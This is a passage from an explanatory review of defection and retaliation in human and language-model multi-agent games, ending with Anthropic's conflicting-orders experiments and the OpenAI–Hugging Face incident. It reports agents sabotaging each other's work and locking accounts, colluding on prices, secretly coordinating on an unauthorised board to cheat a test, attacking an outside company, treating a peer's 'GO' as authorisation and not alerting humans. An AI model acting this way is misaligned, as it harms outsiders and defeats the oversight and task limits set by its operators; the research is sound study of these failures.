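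Suri and Watts tested this on fixed networks. They again planted four computer players that always contributed everything, but now placed them in two adjacent pairs, so that some people had no planted neighbour and could be affected only through other people. People two steps from a planted player contributed slightly less than people in the same positions did when there were no planted players. Direct neighbours also responded less than expected. Those next to two planted players gave more than people next to none, but less than people next to one. Apparently some of them decided to free ride on two partners who always gave.

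Suri and Watts also objected to how Fowler and Christakis had measured distance. When groups change every round, the "steps" partly connect people with their own past. If someone has a good experience and stays generous for three rounds, that person's generosity will look like a chain of influence.

Fowler and Christakis co-wrote the 2013 paper, which restates their earlier result and defends it against a different criticism, that similar people seek each other out in ordinary social networks and so may behave alike without influencing each other. Random regrouping rules out that explanation. This is a good argument for influence at one step, but it does not answer the objection about distance. The new analysis by Jordan and colleagues considers only direct neighbours.

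The Zurich estimates suggest why an effect might be visible after one step but not after two. If a player gives nothing instead of 20 tokens, the average that each of the three partners sees falls by 6.7 tokens. The fitted equations predict that these partners will expect 2.8 tokens less in the next round and give about 2.1 less. Each then meets three new people, who give about 0.2 less the round after, and those people's partners give about 0.02 less. The number of people affected triples at each step, but the effect on each shrinks to about a tenth, so the total shrinks.

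This evidence is incomplete for a lone defector because Suri and Watts planted only cooperators when they looked for effects beyond direct neighbours. When they planted defectors, nearly everyone had one as a direct neighbour, so they could not separate indirect effects from direct ones. People responded about equally to cooperating and defecting neighbours, so defection probably fades as quickly as cooperation did.

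### Retaliation among strangers

The theory of contagious punishment requires each defection among strangers to cause more defections until someone defects against the original defector. The people in Zurich met strangers in every round, so their behaviour shows whether defection spread this way.

The participants cooperated at first, giving about 40 percent of their tokens to strangers. They also passed on some of the harm done to them, since people who had met low contributors gave less to the next group. But they adjusted their contributions gradually, whereas the theory requires them to stop cooperating altogether. When the lasting effect on people's forecasts is included, the same fitted equations predict that if one player gives nothing instead of 20 tokens in the first round, everyone's contributions over the remaining nine rounds fall by a total of about 37 tokens.

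That is almost twice what the player withheld, and nearly all of it hurts other people. In a session of 24, the defector shares a group with only 3 of the other 23 players in any round, and so loses about 2 tokens after gaining 12 by defecting. The strangers' reaction therefore spread harm but was far too weak to deter anyone from defecting.

This experiment tests the theory only indirectly. Contagious punishment depends on the game lasting long enough for the punishment to reach the defector, and this game had only ten rounds. With a fixed end, purely self-interested players would have contributed nothing from the start, so the cooperation in Zurich must have come from people's preferences or their confusion. People who cooperate for those reasons don't need the threat of punishment to do so.

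### Exploiting artificial partners

All of these people believed that their partners were human, including those whose neighbour was one of Suri and Watts's programs. People behave differently when they know that their partner is a machine. The Next Web (2021) reported on experiments, including a prisoner's dilemma game, by Jurgis Karpus, a game theorist and philosopher at the Ludwig Maximilian University of Munich, and colleagues including the neuroscientist Bahador Bahrami. Participants expected artificial agents to cooperate as often as people did, but cooperated less with them and exploited them more.

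The expectations were the same, so neither fear nor the expected gain from defecting can explain the difference. Participants were more willing to take that gain from a program than from a person.

A later comparison of two countries found this attitude in the United States but not in Japan. Americans cooperated less with artificial agents than with humans, and felt bad about exploiting humans but not machines. Japanese participants cooperated equally with both and felt much the same about exploiting either. A cooperative agent's risk of being exploited therefore depends partly on which people it deals with.

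People's cooperation also depends on what they believe about the agent. In *Experimental Exploration* (2025), 30 people played repeated prisoner's dilemmas against language-model agents that the experimenters described as human, as a rule-based program or as a language model. Cooperation differed significantly with the description, but the size of the differences is uncertain because 30 participants are few for comparing several conditions. Finer details of the label may also matter. In *AI's assigned gender affects human-AI cooperation* (Bazazi et al., 2025), 402 people played against partners labelled by gender and as AI or human. The gender given to an AI partner affected how people treated it.

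Agents that respond to defection give people a reason to cooperate even without sympathy. Blonski, Eibelshäuser and colleagues (2024) had people play the repeated prisoner's dilemma against learning algorithms, some built to imitate humans and others to maximise profit. In theory, cooperation should benefit players above a certain threshold, and this threshold predicted people's behaviour better when they faced the profit-maximising algorithms. People who might exploit a passive machine can apparently respond to incentives when the machine reacts to what they do.

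Some of these results apply equally if programs replace both the defector and the cooperators. Any three agents that match the average of the others' contributions will cut their own by a third each round when a defector joins them, whether they are students or programs. And if an agent must make the same move toward all its neighbours, its retaliation will hit bystanders. But the strength of people's reactions may not carry over to programs. The Zurich estimates describe how Swiss students form expectations, and a program may update its own at once or never. There is also no reason to assume that a program shares the human taste for returning unfair treatment.

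Groups of software agents may also be less varied than groups of people. If 23 percent of people are free riders, about 35 percent of randomly formed groups of four contain none, and most groups mix several types. Four agents that run the same model with the same instructions are likely to share a strategy, so a defector that can easily exploit one of them can probably exploit the others easily too.

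## Experiments with language-model agents in games

Researchers can replace one member of a group of language-model agents with a defector. They can also limit every member's memory to the last two rounds, which is hardly possible with people.

### One planted agent in a fishery

In GovSim, the simulated commons described earlier, agents negotiate over a shared stock, which can be fish in a lake, grass in a pasture or a limited allowance for pollution. In 2024, Piatti and colleagues added a newcomer to groups of GPT-4o agents. Its goal was profit, but it had no detailed plan.

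Kulshreshtha and colleagues gave their defector a plan for all 12 rounds. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote five candidate plans and discarded any that broke the rules or did not fit the intended behaviour. It then scored the rest for expected payoff, persuasiveness and similar qualities. After each round it revised the remainder of the best plan in light of what the other agents had said and done. The plans covered six behaviours:

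| Behaviour | What the planted agent does |
|---|---|
| Greedy exploitation | Takes more than its share |
| Strategic deception | Promises restraint, then breaks the promise |
| Threat | Demands a large catch and threatens to empty the lake if anyone objects |
| Punishment | Keeps to a limit until another agent exceeds it, then takes large catches for good |
| First-mover advantage | Takes a lot early, so that the others must accept what is left |
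| Panic buying | Takes a lot early for fear that the others will |

The planning made the defector much more destructive. On an index that combines survival, catch, equality and restraint, a cooperative group of GPT-4.1-mini agents scored 100. A defector with a single unchecked plan brought this down to 51, and one with the full procedure brought it down to 16. The results below therefore describe a well-prepared defector. They are averages over the six behaviours, and the first number in each pair is for a group with no planted agent:

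| Model | Rounds survived | Catch per agent (tons) | Catches that were too large |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 12.0, 6.0 | 120, 55 | 0%, 17% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 12.0, 5.2 | 120, 48 | 0%, 34% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 10.0, 3.5 | 58, 33 | 8%, 63% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8.0, 2.0 | 51, 23 | 34%, 77% |
| Mistral Large | 6.7, 4.6 | 62, 20 | 24%, 31% |
| Mistral 7B | 1.0, 1.0 | 20, 20 | 43%, 80% |

Only the two OpenAI models sustained the lake's fish stock in every run without a defector. Llama 3.3 70B did so in one run out of five, and Mistral 7B never did, so a defector could not make Mistral's groups collapse any sooner. For the weaker models, much of the damage came from overfishing by the ordinary agents.

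With GPT-4.1-mini, some of the ordinary agents must also have taken too much, perhaps in retaliation. The planted agent makes a quarter of all catches in a group of four, so it could not raise the share of excessive catches (last column) above 25 percent on its own, yet that share rose from zero to 34 percent.

But they could have done so without changing their behaviour. In the earlier example, three agents each catch 10 tons a month and the fourth catches 25. By the third month the lake holds 70 tons, of which the group can sustainably take 35, or 8.75 each. If any catch above that equal share counts as too large, the three neighbours are now overfishing even though they still catch 10 tons each. By the time the lake is empty, 10 of the 16 attempted catches, or 62 percent, have been too large, although nobody has retaliated.

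Kulshreshtha and colleagues did not test how much of the collapse came from the defector's catch and how much from the neighbours' reaction. An experimenter could test this by replacing the neighbours with programs that always take 10 tons and checking whether the lake lasts longer.

### What the defector earned

Kulshreshtha and colleagues do not report the defector's catch separately, but they do report a Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone catches the same amount. In a group of four, the largest catch can be at most (1 + 4G) times the average, where G is the Gini coefficient. This gives a rough upper limit on what the defector caught.

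For GPT-5-mini, G was 0.2 and the average catch was 55 tons, so the defector could have caught at most about 99 tons. For GPT-4.1-mini, G was 0.3 and the limit was about 105 tons. Both limits are below the 120 tons that each agent caught when all four cooperated. The defector probably did better than its neighbours but worse than it would have done by cooperating, so this was not exploitation in the sense used here. The limits are approximate because the published figures are rounded and average over different behaviours.

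With Llama 3.1 405B, the limit is about 75 tons, compared with 58 for an agent in a cooperative group. Defecting may have been advantageous there, since a defector has less to lose when its group manages the lake badly.

With GPT-4.1-mini, the fishery collapsed fastest in groups with a first-mover or greedy agent and lasted longest in groups with a punishing agent. This is expected, because a punishing agent cooperates until somebody exceeds its limit. Kulshreshtha and colleagues suggest that punishment may be the best of the six strategies for the individual, because the gain was relatively high. However, that gain is the average for the whole group, and a group catches more when its planted agent mostly cooperates.

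Kulshreshtha and colleagues also tested whether a language model could find the defector. They gave GPT-5.1-mini a description of the task and the conversation so far, and asked it to name any uncooperative agent. One prompt listed 12 psychological warning signs, such as flattery and lack of remorse. A shorter prompt written for this kind of task did better. The detector easily identified threats and greed but mostly missed deception and panic buying.

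This test measures how often the detector correctly named the defector in groups that had one. It does not measure how often the detector would falsely accuse a member of a fully cooperative group. If the other agents act on its accusations, a false one would lead them to retaliate against a cooperator.

### Five defectors among 104 agents

In a group of four, every agent deals with the defector directly, but in the 104-agent network of *When Extremists Enter LLM Societies* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026), most agents had no link to a defector. Each agent had about six neighbours and played a prisoner's dilemma with each of them for five rounds, at the standard payoffs. In some runs, five randomly placed agents had instructions to put their own interest first, exploit trust and never forgive.

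The ordinary agents could retaliate against one neighbour without punishing the others, because they chose a separate move for each neighbour and saw that neighbour's number and the record of their last three rounds together. Even so, cooperation fell from 95.4 to 83.0 percent of all moves with GPT-5.5, and from 77.9 to 65.4 percent with GLM-4.7.

These percentages include the defectors' own moves, but the size of the network can be used to estimate defection among the ordinary agents. The network has 312 links, so agents make 624 moves a round. The table divides up the lost cooperation, assuming that the planted agents always defected, that each had six ordinary neighbours and, as an extreme case, that those neighbours never cooperated with them.

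| Cooperative moves lost per round | GPT-5.5 | GLM-4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 77 | 78 |
| Moves by the defectors | 29 | 23 |
| Moves against the defectors (at most) | 29 | 23 |
| Moves between ordinary agents (at least) | 20 | 31 |

At least a quarter of the cooperation lost with GPT-5.5, and at least two fifths with GLM-4.7, was therefore lost between ordinary agents. This is the best evidence so far that hostility can spread among language-model agents able to identify the culprit. The estimates are rough because the published rates are averages of three runs, reported without margins of error.

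The agents' notes suggest how this could happen. After each round, every ordinary agent rewrote a private note of at most two sentences, focusing on whether cooperation or defection felt safer. In five sample notes, the victim named the agent that had cheated it, but also wrote that cooperation felt unsafe. Each agent used the same note in its games with all its neighbours, so a warning about one defector could make it suspicious of everyone. Chen and colleagues could test this by removing the notes while keeping the records of individual partners.

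Constant defection did not always earn more than mutual cooperation would have. In five sample pairs, the ordinary agent cooperated in the first round and then defected four times. The defector earned 9 points, but it would have earned 15 if both had cooperated in all five rounds. In another sample exchange, the ordinary agent cooperated three times in the hope of restoring trust, and the defector earned 17 points while its victim earned 2. Over five rounds, a constant defector earns more than it would from mutual cooperation only if its partner cooperates at least three times.

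Chen and colleagues also planted agents that spread extreme opinions. In a simulated financial crisis, the other agents' answers on a seven-point scale shifted by an average of 2.79 points with one such agent and 2.76 with ten. These shifts were measured against a survey taken before any interaction, so some of the change may have come from agents writing repeatedly about a crisis. The similar figures therefore may not mean that one agitator is as influential as ten. A comparison group that interacted without an agitator would show how much of the change came from the repeated writing.

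Agents can also recover from such influence. In a simulated election, agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 moved 2.46 points towards the extreme position in the first round, nearly as far as agents running on three other models. By the fifth round they were only 0.74 points from where they started, while the others had barely moved back by the end of their runs.

### Players that go on cooperating

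In these experiments the researchers told the defector to defect. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) instead told every model to maximise its own score and let it choose its moves. Each of their main tournaments started with 24 players: ten classic strategies and two language models, with two copies of each. After each of the first four phases, higher-scoring players became more common and lower-scoring ones less common. The tournaments differed in how likely a match was to end after each round.

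When that probability was 75 percent, the two models behaved in opposite ways. OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini cooperated in 96 percent of its moves and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash in 2 percent. The table shows how many copies of five of the players there were in each phase:

| Player | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3 | Phase 4 | Phase 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-mini | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tit for tat | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
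| Grim trigger | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Suspicious tit for tat (defects first) | 2 | 4 | 7 | 7 | 8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2 | 4 | 8 | 17 | 16 |

Payne and Alloui-Cros describe gpt-4o-mini as naive, but its elimination is weak evidence that it was too forgiving. It cooperated again only 17 percent of the time after a partner had exploited it, and tit for tat, which retaliates against defection, died out in the same phase. After each round, a match had a 25 percent chance of continuing, far below the 50 percent that even grim trigger needs to deter a defector, so most matches ended before anyone could retaliate. The mistake was cooperating in the first round, which gpt-4o-mini sometimes did while mentioning the 75 percent chance that the match would end.

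From the fourth phase onward, only players that opened with defection were left, so Gemini had no one to exploit and nearly everyone earned about 1 point a move. Gemini's average score includes these late phases, which probably explains why it was similar to gpt-4o-mini's (2.21 and 2.17) even though Gemini took over the population and gpt-4o-mini disappeared.

In longer matches, a cooperative player could do well. When the chance of ending was 10 percent, gpt-4o-mini cooperated in 88 percent of its moves and grew from two copies to three, while Gemini stayed at two. The most successful player, a program that estimated its partner's strategy from past moves and chose the best reply, grew from two copies to seven.

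Another tournament, with the same 10 percent chance of ending, included Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku. The first two columns below show how often each model cooperated after two kinds of round. The last column shows the calculated points a constant defector would earn against each model at δ = 0.9 if the model cooperated at first and then kept to those rates. A player would earn 30 points from mutual cooperation.

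| Model | Cooperates after being exploited | Cooperates after both defect | Constant defector's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 63% | 40% | 33 |
| gpt-4o-mini | 47% | 16% | 24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9% | 15% | 19 |

By this calculation, a constant defector could exploit Claude 3 Haiku but not the other two models. But no constant defector took part, and the models might have reacted more strongly to a partner that never cooperated. Their forgiveness also depended on the other players. In the earlier tournament with a 10 percent chance of ending, gpt-4o-mini cooperated after 16 percent of exploitations, compared with 47 percent in this one. Players in this tournament were more cooperative overall, so a defection may more often have looked like a lapse by a usually cooperative partner.

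Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once. They used two copies of each player, so small differences in score could disappear in rounding. In one tournament with a 25 percent chance of ending, the population did not change at all. They write that an older OpenAI model declined in another tournament with the same chance of ending because it was too cooperative, but in their population figures it kept both copies throughout. The contrast between gpt-4o-mini and Gemini in very short matches is large enough to take seriously, but the smaller differences in the other tournaments may be due to chance.

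### When longer memory reduces cooperation

Language-model agents do not always ignore memory they do not need. In theory, a player needs some memory to deter defection, and more should do no harm because the player can ignore the excess. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had two or three copies of the same model play each other for up to 500 rounds, and varied how many past rounds the agents could see, from none to 80. The agents knew that another round was very likely and were told to maximise their long-term total.

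Liu and colleagues tested seven models in four games. Two were the prisoner's dilemma and a public goods game. In the traveller's dilemma, players each name a sum and all have an incentive to name slightly less than the others. In the trust game, one player hands over money that then grows, and another decides how much to return. A longer history reduced cooperation in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. The table gives some of the cooperation rates, including one case in which longer memory did no harm:

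| Game and model | No history | 2 rounds | 10 rounds | 80 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma, GPT-OSS-20B | 47% | 92% | 23% | 21% |
| Public goods, GPT-OSS-120B | 0% | 75% | 23% | 4% |
| Public goods, Llama 3.3 70B | 3% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Traveller's dilemma, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 26% | 89% | 35% | 8% |
| Trust game, Gemma 3 12B | 1% | 51% | 32% | 10% |

In the first column, most models cooperated little, which agrees with theory because nobody can reward or punish past behaviour without any history. Seeing one or two past rounds was usually enough to raise cooperation. The declines with longer histories varied greatly in size, and the count of 18 includes some small ones, such as Mistral 7B's fall from 38 to 35 percent cooperation in the trust game between 2 and 80 rounds. In the prisoner's dilemma, five of the seven models cooperated almost always once they could see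 at least one past round.

A longer record is more likely to contain a defection. If each of two players defects by accident in 1 percent of moves, the chance that the record contains no defections is 96 percent after two rounds and 20 percent after 80. An agent that cooperates only if the record shows no defections will therefore rarely cooperate when it can see 80 rounds. Its own retaliation also enters the record and may provoke more.

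Liu and colleagues tested whether the content of the record mattered or only its length. They kept 80 rounds of the trust game visible but replaced 78 of them with invented mutual cooperation. Cooperation recovered substantially in all five models they tested, but less when they left more of the real history in place. This is strong evidence that the defections in the record caused much of the decline. It also suggests that a defector able to falsify the record could persuade its victims to keep cooperating.

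The decline looks more like lost interest in cooperation than growing anger. Liu and colleagues counted words in the agents' written reasoning and found that words such as "betray" and "risk" were about as frequent with long histories as with short ones. Words about trust and lasting cooperation became rarer as histories grew longer, falling by 57 percent in GPT-OSS-20B. Word counts are a crude measure of intention, though, and an agent's stated reasoning may not determine its move.

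Asking agents to reason before choosing often reduced cooperation. In the game with the largest drop, Llama 3.3 70B with an 80-round history cooperated every time when it answered directly, but only 7 percent of the time when it reasoned first. Liu and colleagues suggest that listing past defections in the written reasoning makes retaliation easier to justify.

Liu and colleagues also trained Mistral 7B on examples of reasoning about the long-term benefits of cooperation. With an 80-round history, its cooperation rate in the public goods game rose from 50 to almost 100 percent. The rate also rose in the three other games, although the examples came only from this one. But 98 percent of the examples ended in cooperation, so the model may simply have learned to cooperate. Because it played against copies of itself, the result does not show whether it would still retaliate against a defector.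 If it would not, the training has made it an exploitable unconditional cooperator.

### Short memories among long ones

The same doubt applies to short memory as a way of forgiving. Liu and colleagues mixed agents that saw two rounds of history with agents that saw 80. In the trust game, Llama 4 Scout agents with the short history cooperated 28 percentage points more often than their long-memory partners. In groups of three playing the public goods game, replacing each additional short-memory agent with a long-memory one generally reduced the group's welfare.

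When one short-memory agent running on GPT-OSS-20B played with two long-memory agents, it cooperated 33 percentage points more often than they did. Liu and colleagues see this as resilience. But in a public goods game, an agent that contributes more than its partners earns less, so the short-memory agent's cooperation also left it worse off than them. Short memory helped most when all the agents had it.

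These games show that long memory can damage cooperation among otherwise cooperative agents. None of them included a planted defector, so they don't show how much memory agents need to protect themselves from one. The sample games from Chen and colleagues suggest that a record of a few rounds is often enough, since most of the victims in those games stopped cooperating after a single defection.

Another experiment asked whether agents would resume cooperation if they lost part of their memory midway. Monoli, Sciangula and colleagues, in *Strategic Amnesia in LLM Agents playing the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, had four OpenAI and Google models play 20 rounds against a program that always defected. From round 14 they changed what the agents could see:

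| History after the change | Cooperation before | Cooperation after |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 25.2% | 19.8% |
| Without the opponent's defections | 26.9% | 21.9% |
| Last 3 rounds only | 24.9% | 20.5% |
| Last 7 rounds only | 25.5% | 18.4% |

Cooperation did not recover in any condition, and Monoli and colleagues infer that the agents had settled into a habit of retaliation. The first row makes this doubtful, because cooperation fell by about as much when the history was left unchanged. The opponent also kept defecting, so refusing to cooperate was the right response with or without the old record. Agents that could see only three rounds still saw three defections. A better test would have the opponent start cooperating when the memory is cut, and compare agents that can still see the old defections with agents that cannot.

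These models were hard to exploit in this experiment. They cooperated in 24 percent of rounds, so the constant defector averaged 1.96 points per round, below the 3 points from mutual cooperation.

These findings are consistent with the theoretical case for memory. Tit for tat needs only the last round, and Press and Dyson proved that a longer memory gives no advantage against an opponent that remembers one round. In theory, an agent should remember enough to retaliate against the right agent. The models that did badly had far more history than this requires, and they did badly because of how they responded to old defections. In a larger population, an agent also has to track which partner did what, and its own memory doesn't help with strangers. Reputation systems can provide the missing information, and later tests include both these systems and contracts.

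### Do toy games say anything about advanced agents?

The Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that helped fund two of the researchers behind *The Memory Curse*, has objected that toy games reveal little about advanced agents. The objection is reasonable because the prisoner's dilemma appears throughout models' training text, and a model may therefore repeat a familiar answer that it would not apply to a dispute over a shared server. Payne and Alloui-Cros varied the length of matches to make memorised answers less useful, but the advice to defect when a match is about to end also appears in textbooks.

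Results also change with details unrelated to the game's incentives. Llama 3.3 70B's cooperation rate can change by 93 percentage points depending on whether it reasons before answering. Cooperation rates from these games are therefore a poor basis for predicting how often an agent will cooperate at work.

Cooperation also does not change consistently enough from weaker models to stronger ones to allow a forecast. In the 2025 tournaments, the newer Gemini model cooperated in 85 percent of moves and the older one in 63 percent when matches had a 10 percent chance of ending. With an 80-round history, GPT-OSS-120B always cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma while the smaller GPT-OSS-20B rarely did, but in the public goods game both cooperated about 5 percent of the time or less. Most of the models in these experiments are well behind the best ones available in late 2026. The main exception is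 GPT-5.5 in the network of 104 agents, where five defectors still reduced cooperation among the others.

Some conclusions do not depend on the model, however. The payoffs guarantee that a partner that always cooperates will lose to a defector, however intelligent both are. Games can also disprove general claims. A single well-run counterexample, even with an old model in an artificial game, is enough to refute the claim that agents with longer memories will always cooperate better.

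Games are also useful for finding causes. Liu and colleagues could replace 78 rounds of history and leave everything else unchanged, which is rarely possible when something goes wrong in a working system. A cause found this way is still a hypothesis about more capable agents, which researchers would have to test in a more realistic setting. Games are least informative about how far hostility might go, because agents can harm each other only through moves the rules allow, whereas coding agents that share a computer can delete or sabotage each other's work.

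## Agents with real tools in shared systems

Coding agents can run commands, edit each other's files and shut down each other's programs, so in a dispute they can do much more harm than they could by withholding a contribution. The clearest experimental example is in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), which covers several experiments with its Claude models.

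### Three agents with incompatible orders

In the main experiment, three copies of the same model worked on one server, which ran a program written in Python. Anthropic told each copy to rewrite the program in a different language and told none of them about the others. Anthropic ran 120 four-hour episodes per model.

The server could run only one version, so each agent undid the others' work by doing its own job. Nobody had planted a defector or ordered any agent to harm another, but agents of every model soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They protected their own work and sabotaged the others' work more and more aggressively. Some repeatedly shut down competing programs, some locked other agents' accounts, and some planted malicious code disguised as another agent's.

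The conflict started much like the cycle of retaliation that a mistake sets off between two tit-for-tat players, but forgiveness alone could not end it. The agents still had incompatible orders, so one that forgave an overwrite would soon suffer another. The disguised code made the conflict worse because a victim could blame and retaliate against the wrong agent. Anthropic does not say how often that happened.

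Anthropic sorted the episodes by how they ended:

| Outcome | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Truce | All three agents agreed to a settlement |
| Force | One agent locked the others out |
| Passivity | All but one agent gave up |
| Not settled | The conflict was still unresolved when time ran out |

Episodes with Mythos 5 ended in a truce 98 percent of the time. Most episodes with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or remained unsettled. Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 mostly reached an outcome within two hours.

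Many conflicts ended once the agents realised that the others had different orders and meant no harm. They apologised, removed their malicious code and asked a human to decide. This resembles contrite tit for tat, which also works only if both sides agree on what happened. Anthropic suspects that the older models kept escalating because they did not consider the other agents' goals. It could test this by telling some groups about the conflicting orders at the start. If those groups still fought, the cause would be the agents' determination to finish their tasks rather than a misunderstanding.

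Episodes that end in a truce can include hostile acts earlier on. In some runs with the Mythos models, one agent locked the others out, then reversed the lockout and agreed to a truce. Anthropic points out that more capable agents can use force sooner.

The settlements also favoured some agents over others. When all but one agent gave up, the hostility stopped, but the agent that persisted got its way, much as a constant defector does among unconditional cooperators. In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents held a contest to see which version of the program performed best. In one, the agent working in the language Rust proposed criteria that looked neutral but would probably favour Rust. That agent won, and the other two accepted the result and abandoned their assignments.

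Agents that share a goal can avoid such conflicts by working on separate files. Anthropic had groups of up to 80 agents build a computer game together. Agents running on Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 edited the same files, but their changes often clashed, and the agents abandoned most of these changes. Agents running on Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview got most of their changes accepted, but mainly because each kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents both shared files extensively and got most of their changes accepted.

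### When every agent makes the same choice

Cooperation can also fail without a lone defector or retaliation. When Anthropic had agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma and let them communicate, the agents all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time, which lowered their rewards. Anthropic gives no figures for this game.

If both players run the same model and have the same information, whatever leads one to defect will probably lead the other to defect too, and neither will have a cooperator to exploit. An agent that expects to be the only defector may therefore be wrong because the others reason as it does.

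Anthropic's other experiments show how similar agents' choices can be. In an early version of the game-building experiment, 30 agents started at the same time, and 18 of them each created a separate line of work with the same name. In another experiment, agents had to get jobs through a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They set up programs that requested access 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117, or about one in 20,000. The agents overused a shared resource even though none was unusually greedy.

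Anthropic expects agents in ordinary use to vary more, since they will have different backgrounds and will not all be Claude models. But it still expects them to behave more alike than people would in the same situation.

### One unreliable source

A defector can exploit trust in what it says as well as trust in what it will do. Anthropic tested this with a listener agent that made 10 to 15 decisions per episode, such as which route to take, based on reports from four scripted programs acting as scouts. One scout told lies that affected the decisions, at a fixed rate. The scouts' reports overlapped, so the listener could in principle identify the liar by comparing them, but nobody warned it that a scout might be unreliable.

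Mythos 5 chose the right route about 85 percent of the time even when one scout lied often, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62 percent. The liar can indefinitely mislead a history-ignoring agent, which trusts every report equally. A listener that remembers which scout contradicted the others can ignore only that scout. This protects the listener without harming the honest scouts, unlike retaliation in a public goods game, which also harms cooperators.

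But more suspicion is not always better. In a second experiment, groups of four agents chose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts that all four agents knew favoured the worse option, while facts known only to individual agents favoured the better one. Mythos 5 groups chose the better option about 85 percent of the time, compared with 17 to 36 percent for groups using other models. A single agent with all the facts nearly always chose the better option.

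An agent that always distrusts whoever disagrees with the majority would catch the lying scout but ignore an honest member with decisive evidence. Anthropic therefore argues that making agents uniformly more or less trusting would solve one problem but worsen the other. Choosing between strict and tolerant punishment involves a similar trade-off.

### Misconduct by example

Agents can cooperate well with each other and still harm outsiders. In another Anthropic experiment, three to eight competing agents sold goods, each trying to maximise its own profit. When they could communicate privately, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Even without a direct channel, they matched one another's prices by watching a public list.

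In a much more serious case in July 2026, AI agents being tested at OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the test measured the agents' hacking ability with reduced safeguards. The agents were supposed to work separately, but some that were stuck on their tasks found an unauthorised way to leave messages for one another. They used it to look for ways to cheat, which led to the attack.

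METR, which evaluates AI models, investigated the attack with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 of them took part in the attack. About 95 percent of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model and about 5 percent on GPT-5.6 Sol.

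Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face hoped to learn how the test was scored so that they could make their cheating look legitimate. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task. One gave its reasons for carrying on as "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Hugging Face had done nothing to the agents, so the attack was not retaliation. It is closer to the experiment in which people cheated more after watching an actor from their own group cheat.

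The attack gained the agents nothing because they had misunderstood the test. Many had already obtained the correct answer by cheating, but believed that the scoring system would also check how they had found it. OpenAI's version did not check this, so they could have submitted the answer.

Some agents also followed other agents' instructions. OpenAI describes one that paused because its task did not authorise an attack on an outside company. Another agent then wrote "GO" on the message board and set a six-minute deadline. The first agent took this as authorisation and continued, although the other had no authority to approve anything. It seems to have been obeying the other agent more than copying it.

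OpenAI believes the unauthorised communication grew out of training in which agents work together on a shared task. One researcher told METR that agents had learned to collaborate in certain settings, which could also explain why they accepted each other's requests. If so, training agents to help legitimate teammates may also make them more likely to help strangers with harmful aims.

The agents often made sacrifices for one another. Some ran experiments that could ruin their own test results but might give the others useful information. One agent could have kept working for much longer, but others pressed it to end its run for the benefit of the group. It agreed, reasoning that its own chances were probably close to zero anyway. A lone defector could easily exploit partners this willing to make sacrifices. METR found that a small fraction of agents stayed focused on their own tasks, but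 it did not notice any of these encouraging others to do the work that would help everyone.

Some agents also showed hostility. One complained that others were blocking its work and ignoring its requests to pause. Another found that someone had changed shared files after it had asked everyone not to, and suspected a reckless or malicious agent. The agents in Anthropic's main experiment had similar suspicions, but in that experiment only one agent could complete its task. At OpenAI, a reliable way to cheat would have helped all the agents, so they had more reason to settle their disputes.

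Not all the agents went along with the attack. Some left after seeing what the others were doing. When one asked whether it should email the owner of a dataset for access, another objected, and the first dropped the idea. OpenAI reports that a few took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data. But METR found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none of them did.

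### How much influence did peers have?

Judging by participation, the influence looks strong. METR identified 533 agents that had been active on the message board for at least four hours before the attack began. Only about 20 percent were involved at first, but the number rose quickly after one agent made a technical breakthrough, and more than 90 percent soon joined.

But the breakthrough also gave every agent a better reason to join, whatever the others were doing. Nearly all of them ran on the same model and read the same announcements, so many of them could have decided to join independently. Eighteen of Anthropic's agents had chosen the same name for their work without needing an example to follow.

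The agents on the message board were also unusual to begin with. Anderson, of the Cooperative AI Foundation, points out in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that an agent was unlikely to discover the board unless it was already looking for ways to cheat. Such an agent may have cited its peers' conduct to justify what it would have done anyway, so Anderson considers the strength of the peers' influence unclear.

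The figures support his point about who found the board. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents, so at most about 6 percent used it, taking 20,000 as the minimum. Of the 898 tasks in the test, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model. These accounted for 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed, so each was about 47 times as likely to come up as a task that some model had solved. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* adds that agents that could work longer on a task were more likely to take part in the message board.

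The agents' stated reasons are also mostly about the test. METR examined the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, counting every reason each one gave:

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| To learn about or reach the scoring system | 97 |
| To find solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| To gain shared access or resources | 66 |
| To explore an opportunity | 44 |
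| To carry out an assignment from another agent | 25 |
| To restart the program they were supposed to attack | 25 |
| To help other agents | 21 |

At most 46 of the 100 mentioned either an assignment or a wish to help others. These counts are uncertain because AI agents classified the reasons and METR did not have time to check them in detail. An agent may also follow an example without mentioning it in its reasoning.

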